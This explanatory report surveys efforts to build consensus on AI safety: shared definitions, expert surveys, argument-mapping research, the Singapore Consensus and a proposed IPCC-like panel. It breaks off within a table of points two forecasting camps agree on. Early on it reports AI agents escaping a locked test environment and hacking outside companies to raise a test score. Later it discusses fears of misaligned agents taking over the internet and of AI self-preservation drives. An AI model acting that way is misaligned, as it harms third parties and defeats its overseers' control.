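# Building a broad consensus on how to pursue safe AI

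## What counts as agreement on safe AI, and whose agreement is needed

Building consensus on safe AI means getting researchers, companies and governments to agree, closely enough to act together, on how to develop advanced AI without a disaster. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is, how soon the danger could come and what to do about it. Some want to stop or slow development, while others think a slowdown is the greater danger because a rival country could take the lead.

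Governments took up the question together in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and asked for a shared scientific assessment. The second edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated, and that risk management techniques were getting better but remained insufficient.

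In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By mid-September the heads of rival companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had said publicly that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Donald Trump as obstacles.

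### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, but lawmakers need a definition that is easier to measure. California's frontier AI law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), applies the term to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because fixed numbers become outdated, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with leads from Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no computing threshold.

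Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An agent that attacks a target nobody asked it to attack is misaligned. A model that helps a criminal on request is being misused, which is a separate problem that needs different remedies. Developers, users and the wider public can want different things, and Bengio and colleagues do not say in their glossary whose intentions count.

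Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, uses the term in nearly the same sense. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the White House Accord, a voluntary text that six US companies signed in September 2026, uses "super intelligence" just as a name for AI. Two people can therefore both favour commitments on superintelligence but mean quite different kinds of AI.

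Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds up. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on, and the company wrote that a model able to design its successor unaided did not yet exist. Three months later, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two accounts differ partly because in June the company used the term only for the complete loop, in which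 AI designs its successor unaided, though progress may also have sped up over the summer.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. It is far narrower than "catastrophic risk", which under the California law starts with a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Qiao and colleagues put catastrophic and existential risks in one category, and judged that nobody yet understands well what conditions could trigger them. Someone can take a billion-dollar accident seriously and still think extinction is far-fetched, so people can discuss "AI risk" for some time without noticing that they mean different risks.

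### What each group can decide

Researchers can gather evidence, devise tests and propose shared definitions, but they cannot bind anyone. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and deliberately made no policy recommendations. The United Nations' panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, also has a scientific rather than regulatory role, according to the UN's *AI explained*. Some researchers also work for AI companies. The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal for tools to slow automated AI research, were employees of frontier developers.

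Companies know the most about their own models and control them directly. A company can delay a release, pause training or give outsiders access. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training. But a company cannot make its rivals do the same. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, so each keeps racing.

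Amodei sorted his proposals by whose agreement they need. Anthropic could decide on its own to admit outside evaluators, and it did so. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need the agreement of the other frontier developers in democratic countries, and some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support. Any arrangement that includes authoritarian states needs the agreement of governments on both sides. Altman took a slightly different view, welcoming federal standards but telling the public that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, ABC News reported.

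Governments can compel developers to act, and the Californian text in AGORA illustrates what one government can do alone. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry civil penalties.

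But a California law does not slow AI development in Beijing, and a government that can write rules may lack the people to enforce them. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries and found that about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. They also noted that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether its safeguards are fully in place. They concluded that no single country or other actor can easily handle every step from spotting a risk to responding to an incident.

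### Five levels of agreement

Reports of "consensus" on AI can refer to very different achievements. It helps to separate five levels.

1. **That there is a problem.** On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) announced its scientific panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.
2. **On the goal.** Contributors from Chinese companies and British universities put their names to a World Internet Conference report that wants frontier AI to serve humanity safely.
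3. **On the means.** Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company, and Altman said OpenAI would have them too.
4. **On what would trigger action.** Developers add safeguards before release if their tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon.
5. **On a commitment others can check.** Six US companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.

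More specific agreement is harder to reach and is often weaker than it looks. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically commit a company to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability. But the California law lets each large developer define its own thresholds, so the companies agree that thresholds should exist but have not necessarily agreed where to set them. Similarly, anyone can find out on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but meeting that deadline doesn't show that the auditor can see enough to judge the models.

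The Future of Life Institute's petition and Amodei's essay show that agreement at one level may not extend to the next. Both say AI could greatly improve health and prosperity, and both name the loss of human control over AI among the dangers. They are close on the problem and, at least on paper, on the goal, but they differ on the means. The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and strong public support. Amodei wants pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. He argues that not building the technology would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. So although AI's critics and its builders now agree on the danger, that agreement gives a legislator almost no guidance on what to write into a bill.

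People do not always reach the levels of agreement in order. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who only wants dependable products may both favour embedded evaluators, while agreeing little about the problem evaluators should address.

### Consensus, compromise and convergence

Standards bodies have had to define consensus carefully because they cannot publish without it. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires participants to try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the entry, consensus need not mean unanimity.

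Diplomats use a looser test. In United Nations practice, the chair proposes a text and declares consensus if nobody formally objects, according to *Paragraph on "Consensus"* (Hill, 2015), a message to an internet governance mailing list. A delegation that dislikes the text but keeps quiet counts as part of the consensus.

For AI, the useful definition of consensus is agreement wide enough among the parties who matter that they can act on it together. Which parties matter depends on the measure. If one developer ignores a shared definition of "AI incident", the others lose little. But if one frontier developer or one large country does not join a common limit on the pace of AI development, it may undo the limit for everybody, because the rest will not hold back while it pulls ahead. Such a limit needs near-unanimous agreement only among the few parties who could break it.

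Consensus requires more than a simple majority, according to the IT Law Wiki, which cites the American standards body ANSI. The superintelligence petition has 71,390 signatures. Its early signatories included five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, and AI Safety Newsletter described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This is good evidence of wide support, but it can't show consensus, because a petition doesn't record who objects to it.

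In a compromise, each side gives something up. Amodei compared an international speed limit on self-improving AI to a Cold War arms treaty under which both powers capped their missiles but kept their deterrent, without having to change their minds about each other. He defended such a compromise by arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage.

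Convergence means that people's views become more alike. Altman, for example, had been a leading advocate of acceleration, but after his company's agents broke into other firms, he began to say that developers might have to pace their work. In the International AI Safety Report, experts converged on what the evidence shows about capabilities and current safeguards, but still differed on how fast capabilities will improve and how severe the risks may become. People can therefore agree on the facts and still be far from consensus on action, and they can also take the same step for reasons they would never accept from one another.

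### Three open questions

How far agreement can go depends on whether the opposing camps share goals and on which of their disagreements matter most. Evidence can bring them together if they want the same outcome but differ about the facts, while camps that want different outcomes will have to bargain. Some disagreements matter less than others. Two people may argue for years over the probability of extinction even though both would support the same safety test whichever estimate was right.

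Time pressure may push parties to settle, or it may leave them with a text too vague to enforce. Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

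### Why seek consensus, and why not

The case for consensus rests mostly on competition. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground, so caution requires others to slow down too. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. Agreement on the facts does not remove that dilemma, but it lets governments with different values argue from the same starting point. Broad consensus can still be too ambitious a goal. Before the February 2026 AI summit in India, the nonprofit Partnership on AI judged in *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan* that broad agreement on governance "remains elusive" and turned to technical standards and regional partnerships, which require fewer parties to agree.

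A more serious objection is that consensus can suppress a minority that happens to be right. A chair who asks only for formal objections records silence as agreement, and drafters tend to cut whatever someone refuses to sign. Calls for a slowdown once came largely from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, according to Axios, but by July 2026 co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies were making them. If everyone had been required to agree on the prevailing view in 2023, that position might have disappeared from the discussion. This does not prove the early campaigners right. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. And the minority that is right today could be the people who oppose slowing down. The objection is strongest against consensus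 about what is true. It is weaker against agreement to run tests and report incidents, because dissenters can accept both without giving up their views, and the results may support those views.

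## Finding out what researchers agree and disagree about

Building consensus starts with finding out what people actually dispute. To do this, researchers have surveyed experts, analysed recorded arguments, compared what neighbouring fields publish, and written joint statements that a large group of scientists could accept. The results do not always match, partly because the methods address different questions.

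### Surveys of AI experts

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey meant to explain this gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship Field was taking part in.

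Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Respondents were more divided on whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated (43% agreed) and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about (42% agreed). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

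Since 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The 77% therefore reflects less agreement than it seems to, because a person can accept that researchers "should be concerned" without thinking the danger is large.

Field found that answers tended to follow two patterns. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated, that people can switch off a misbehaving AI, and that AGI should come sooner. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want more caution. Some of the correlations are as weak as 0.25, so the respondents do not divide neatly into two camps.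 On whether self-preservation drives will emerge, safety researchers averaged 3.71 out of 5, and academics and industry staff about 3.35. On whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The sample included few safety researchers, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that the groups differ more over whether people could still stop an AI than over whether it would try to preserve itself.

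### Does concern come from knowledge?

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which the detailed results contradict.) Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15% thought we can always just turn off the AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

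Field concluded that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was modest (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the terms, because those who already worry have more reason to read the safety literature. The safety fellows in the sample learned these terms through their work, and they would strengthen the correlation even if learning the terms had never changed anyone's mind. Field also acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

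Two other results in the survey make ignorance a less convincing explanation. First, 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, although far fewer knew the technical name for the argument, so people can know an idea without its jargon. Second, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that any text had an effect. This suggests that missing information is not the whole problem, but a five-minute excerpt is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

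The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's argument and say that worry comes from knowing too little engineering. The survey can't show which side is right, because it measured knowledge and opinion at the same time. Finding out would take an experiment that taught the safety literature to randomly chosen sceptics over several weeks, and engineering to randomly chosen worriers. Explaining the terms takes little effort and will prevent some confusion, but people trying to build consensus shouldn't expect it to change many minds.

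### Larger and newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers, in 2023. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who got that version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Such results go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2047 in this survey and 2060 in a similar one a year earlier.

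Critics disagree about which way such surveys may be biased. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, because a person who expects AI to become very powerful has more to hope for and more to fear.

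A public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can affect survey results. The organisers gave the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to different wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

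Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by the British research programme Responsible AI UK, analyses written answers in which AI researchers described their worries in their own words. Existential risk did not reach the top ten. This does not contradict the 2023 result, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still mention misinformation or job losses first when asked an open question. A campaigner could quote either survey as showing what "AI researchers think", so anyone using these figures should say what the question was.

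The newest survey comes closer to a policy question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This suggests that unease about the pace has spread well beyond safety campaigners. But "slowing or stopping" groups people who would accept Amodei's speed limit with people who want a prohibition, so legislators can't tell from the figure how much slower the majority wants development to be.

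Researchers' views also vary by employer and by topic. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get the original creators' explicit permission.

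AI safety researchers are less united than outsiders tend to assume. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some named its support for the leading AI companies, and others named its advocacy of a pause. McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so the numbers are minimum counts. The interviews still show that people can know the safety literature well and disagree.

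### Taking arguments apart

A survey records what people think but has little room for their reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and that its authors revised in September 2026, started instead from arguments that experts had already made in public. The authors used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews that often last two or three hours. They had language models do the analysis in six steps:

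1. The models pick out what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and summarise it.
2. They extract each conclusion and the premises that support it, including premises that the speaker never stated but that the argument needs.
3. They label each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.
4. They link the premises into a chain, marking which of them work together and what follows from them.
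5. They pair each optimistic chain on a topic with each pessimistic chain by another speaker, and ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
6. In the remaining pairs they look for premises that contradict each other, and ask which of these contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A contradiction that depends on no other is a "root" of the disagreement.

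Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each step separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compares their work and decides.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both appeared on the podcast. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so engineers can start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made jet engines safe over decades. He also argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and that because many developers will be building AI at once, people can use the good systems against any that go rogue.

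Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Guaranteeing control would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added his unstated premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. He also argued that a system able to modify itself cannot be completely verified, and that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

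The models found seven contradictions between the two chains, of which three were roots:

- Will AI capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (a forecast)
- Can good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people can recover from failures? (cause and effect)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to risks that people cannot recover from? (a fact)

The other four contradictions, including the one between the jet engine and the perpetual motion machine, would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues point out that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so they don't disagree about values.

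This is clearer, though it may still be more complicated than it needs to be. The second and third roots both present LeCun as disagreeing with the premise that existential risks allow no second chance. He can accept that premise, which is true by definition because an existential catastrophe is permanent. He doubts that a failure of AI would be that kind of catastrophe. Both roots may therefore come down to whether a serious failure would leave people time to respond. It is also odd to class the third root as factual when it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

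Across the whole collection, the models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82% as real disagreements. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots of these disagreements, forecasts 25.7% and value judgements 11.1%. Facts made up 19.0%, although 38.6% of all the premises in these arguments were factual. Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts making up nearly half of the roots. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disputes about AI companions. One guest, for example, accepted that an AI companion could reduce loneliness but still thought real human interaction was preferable. That part of the collection was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

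Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides rarely disagree about current facts. Their method supports a slightly weaker claim, because they count a factual disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible statements about the same thing. If an optimist cites the safety record of jet engines and a pessimist cites software bugs, neither contradicts the other, even though each may think the other's facts are irrelevant.

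The language models also had to interpret a good deal, because about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Speakers left out value judgements more often than any other type of premise. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. However, they could see the models' version, which makes agreement easier, and they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements into types. The guests of one podcast are also not a representative sample of AI researchers. Still, the main finding has some independent support, because a project that brought opposed forecasters together for months also traced their dispute more to forecasts and causal models than to moral conflict.

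### Five kinds of disagreement

What people can do about a disagreement depends on what kind it is. Koçak and colleagues sort premises by their role in an argument. Their scheme would be more useful for building consensus if it grouped together forecasts and causal claims about future AI, because the same research and events can test both, and if it had separate categories for the burden of proof and for interests. People who disagree about definitions first need a shared vocabulary.

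| Kind | Example | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a current model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon | Tests and published data |
| Forecasts | Whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up | Research and events, sometimes too late |
| Values | Whether a change that benefits people on average is acceptable if it ruins some of them | Bargaining, compensation, votes |
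| Burden of proof | Whether developers must show that a system is safe or critics that it is dangerous | A rule about who must show what, and when |
| Interests | Whether a company would accept a limit that costs it revenue | Incentives, disclosure, outside checks |

Facts can change while people argue about them. On the podcast, LeCun said that language models gave no meaningful help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offered. He was talking about the models of that time, and developers who test newer models can no longer rule out such help.

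Experts' forecasts can differ widely even when the question is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%. We can wait to see who is right about that without anyone being harmed. Waiting is riskier for the forecasts that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about, because if Yampolskiy is right, we might only find out through the catastrophe itself.

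A disagreement about who bears the burden of proof can look like a disagreement about facts. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argued on the podcast that claims of existential risk from AI make no testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The Future of Life Institute's petition against superintelligence puts the burden on developers instead. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could still disagree about who must prove their case, and more evidence about the probability would not resolve their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues count disputes over what is valid evidence as disputes about values, but acknowledge that their scheme does not separate them from ordinary disputes about values.

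People rarely cite their own interests, such as their salary, as reasons for their views. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, but they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Money may have shaped those guests' opinions, but optimists may also be more willing to work for AI companies. Safety researchers have interests too, because their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Having an interest doesn't make someone's argument wrong, but it does mean that persuading a company may not be enough, because the company can accept every premise and still refuse a limit that its competitors would ignore.

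### Comparing the ethics and safety literatures

Some of the most bitter disputes about AI have been between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers, though both want more care taken with the technology. Ethics researchers have concentrated on harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions and data collection without consent, while safety researchers have concentrated on failures that more capable systems could cause. The two fields compete for money and public attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) compared 3,550 papers to see whether they also work on some of the same problems.

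The ethics half contained 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so the authors assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection, 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers, up to July 2025. They used software to find which terms and topics occurred together, and listed the risks and remedies that each field studies. One author then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories. In one round, the annotator could use categories from either field's list, which revealed overlaps such as an ethics paper that fitted a safety category.

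Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven groups of risks that both fields address:

- people cannot understand or explain what AI systems do
- developers misjudge what a system should do or is able to do
- benchmarks are unreliable and results hard to reproduce
- governance is weak, including coordination between countries
- developers disclose too little about their data
- systems meet conditions that differ from their training data
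- people use AI maliciously

They propose working on such "bridging problems" together, without first trying to reconcile the two communities' philosophies.

Ethics and safety researchers can work on the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of an AI system mainly so that people can hold someone accountable when it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers look at whether benchmark results are fair to different groups, and safety researchers look at whether a test reveals dangerous abilities. Both could support a law requiring developers to publish how they test their models, but they would probably disagree about which tests to require first.

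The study also found that papers in the two fields have become more alike, with safety papers moving towards ethics more than ethics papers have moved towards safety, though the authors caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. The fields still differ in method. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do, and safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, which the ethics field has not taken up.

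This kind of map shows which topics people work on, but not whether they agree. Two papers about benchmarks can make opposite recommendations, and readers often can't tell from the titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside conflicts in which one field's gain is the other's loss, and left out blog posts, where much of the argument takes place. Their results are therefore good evidence that joint projects are possible, but we can't learn much from them about how deeply the two fields still disagree.

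### Joint scientific statements

The methods so far let an outsider describe the dispute. Researchers can also write a joint statement, working out for themselves what they are all willing to sign. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is one such statement, on research priorities. A committee of eight scientists from universities and research institutes in North America, China and Singapore prepared a draft, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and members of several governments' AI safety institutes, all in a personal capacity.

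They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they know. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information. Possible areas for AI include ways of verifying claims and common thresholds for unacceptable risk.

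At a second meeting in May 2026, more than 100 participants from 13 countries updated the text. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. According to the companion report, some of these principles are much better established than others, and practices for groups of interacting agents are among the least mature.

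The agreement is wide because it covers a narrow range of questions. Both editions exclude AI policy, so they take no position on whether to slow down, who should pay for the research or what should happen if it fails. The writers of the 2025 edition also avoided a dispute over terminology by stating that their definitions were for use in the document and no better than anyone else's. The account of the drafting describes rounds of comments but no vote or dissenting notes, so a reader can't tell whether everyone was enthusiastic about a given priority or just didn't object to it. A long list of research topics is also easy to accept, because adding one person's favourite doesn't require removing another's. Ranking the topics under a fixed budget would be a harder test of consensus.

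The International AI Safety Report instead summarises evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, led 96 experts in writing the first full edition for the Paris summit of February 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Bommasani (2025) explained in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed, and that they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it reports its methods and limits. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also cite Field's survey and the first Singapore statement.

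Because the report makes no policy recommendations, the agreements it records are mostly about how to think about a problem. Openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, are one example. According to Bommasani, the first edition noted broad agreement that people should judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists, but experts still disagreed about how large that danger was. The agreement is modest progress, but it lets researchers measure the added danger instead of arguing about whether openness is good.

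### Could NeurIPS become AI's climate panel?

Bommasani argues that no established body forms a consensus on AI policy, which is a different task from summarising evidence. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024, should take on the work of forming one and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The proposal predates the United Nations' own scientific panel on AI, which is also modelled on the IPCC.

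The IPCC publishes a major assessment roughly every five years. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them based on expertise, region, gender and discipline. The selected experts try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can describe alternative interpretations or attach dissenting comments. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

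Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with trials that need few resources: a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and public debates with surveys of attendees before and after the conference. The first topics would be technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether laws should cover models based on the computing power used to train them, as California's does. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures.

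Bommasani argues that AI researchers can reach consensus even though their views differ enormously. Some experts expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and reached consensus only after sustained effort. People who disagree about the biggest questions can still want the same tools, such as better ways of measuring AI systems. Where nobody knows the answer, researchers can agree on a procedure for finding out.

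The second and third parts of the reply are convincing, and the Singapore statements support them. The comparison with climate science is less convincing. The IPCC produced six assessments in 37 years, while expert forecasts about AI moved by 13 years between two surveys taken a year apart. Climate scientists could also test their models against a long record of measurements, whereas the main dispute over AI concerns systems that do not exist yet. Bommasani implicitly concedes some of this by favouring questions that depend on scientific expertise over broader ones, such as whether regulating AI now is a good idea.

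NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it already uses in reviewing papers.

Critics of the IPCC say that its search for consensus favours outcomes that scientists can agree to put numbers on, and plays down extreme possibilities. An AI panel could have the same problem, because Bommasani acknowledges that extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most. If the panel published only what its members agreed on, it could say a great deal about benchmarks and almost nothing about loss of control. To avoid that, it would have to publish the full range of its members' estimates for the worst outcomes, along with their reasons.

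## Checking whether opposed camps want the same outcome

People on opposite sides of the AI debate often tell each other that they want the same outcome and disagree only about how to reach it. This is hard to check because nearly everyone says they want AI to go well. The useful evidence therefore comes from cases where opponents had to be specific about what they want.

### Two opposite forecasts and a joint article

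In April 2025 two groups published opposite accounts of where AI was heading. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. They expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, possibly through superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will bring gradual growth, as electricity and the internet did. They think it takes a long time to get people to adopt a technology and to make it reliable in the real world, and that cleverer models won't change that.

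Larsen and Kapoor met in July 2025 at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who also attended, drafted a list of what the two groups agreed on, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

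The writers agreed on eleven points, though most leave something in dispute. Many of them depend on the term "strong AGI", which the writers defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans.

| What both groups accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
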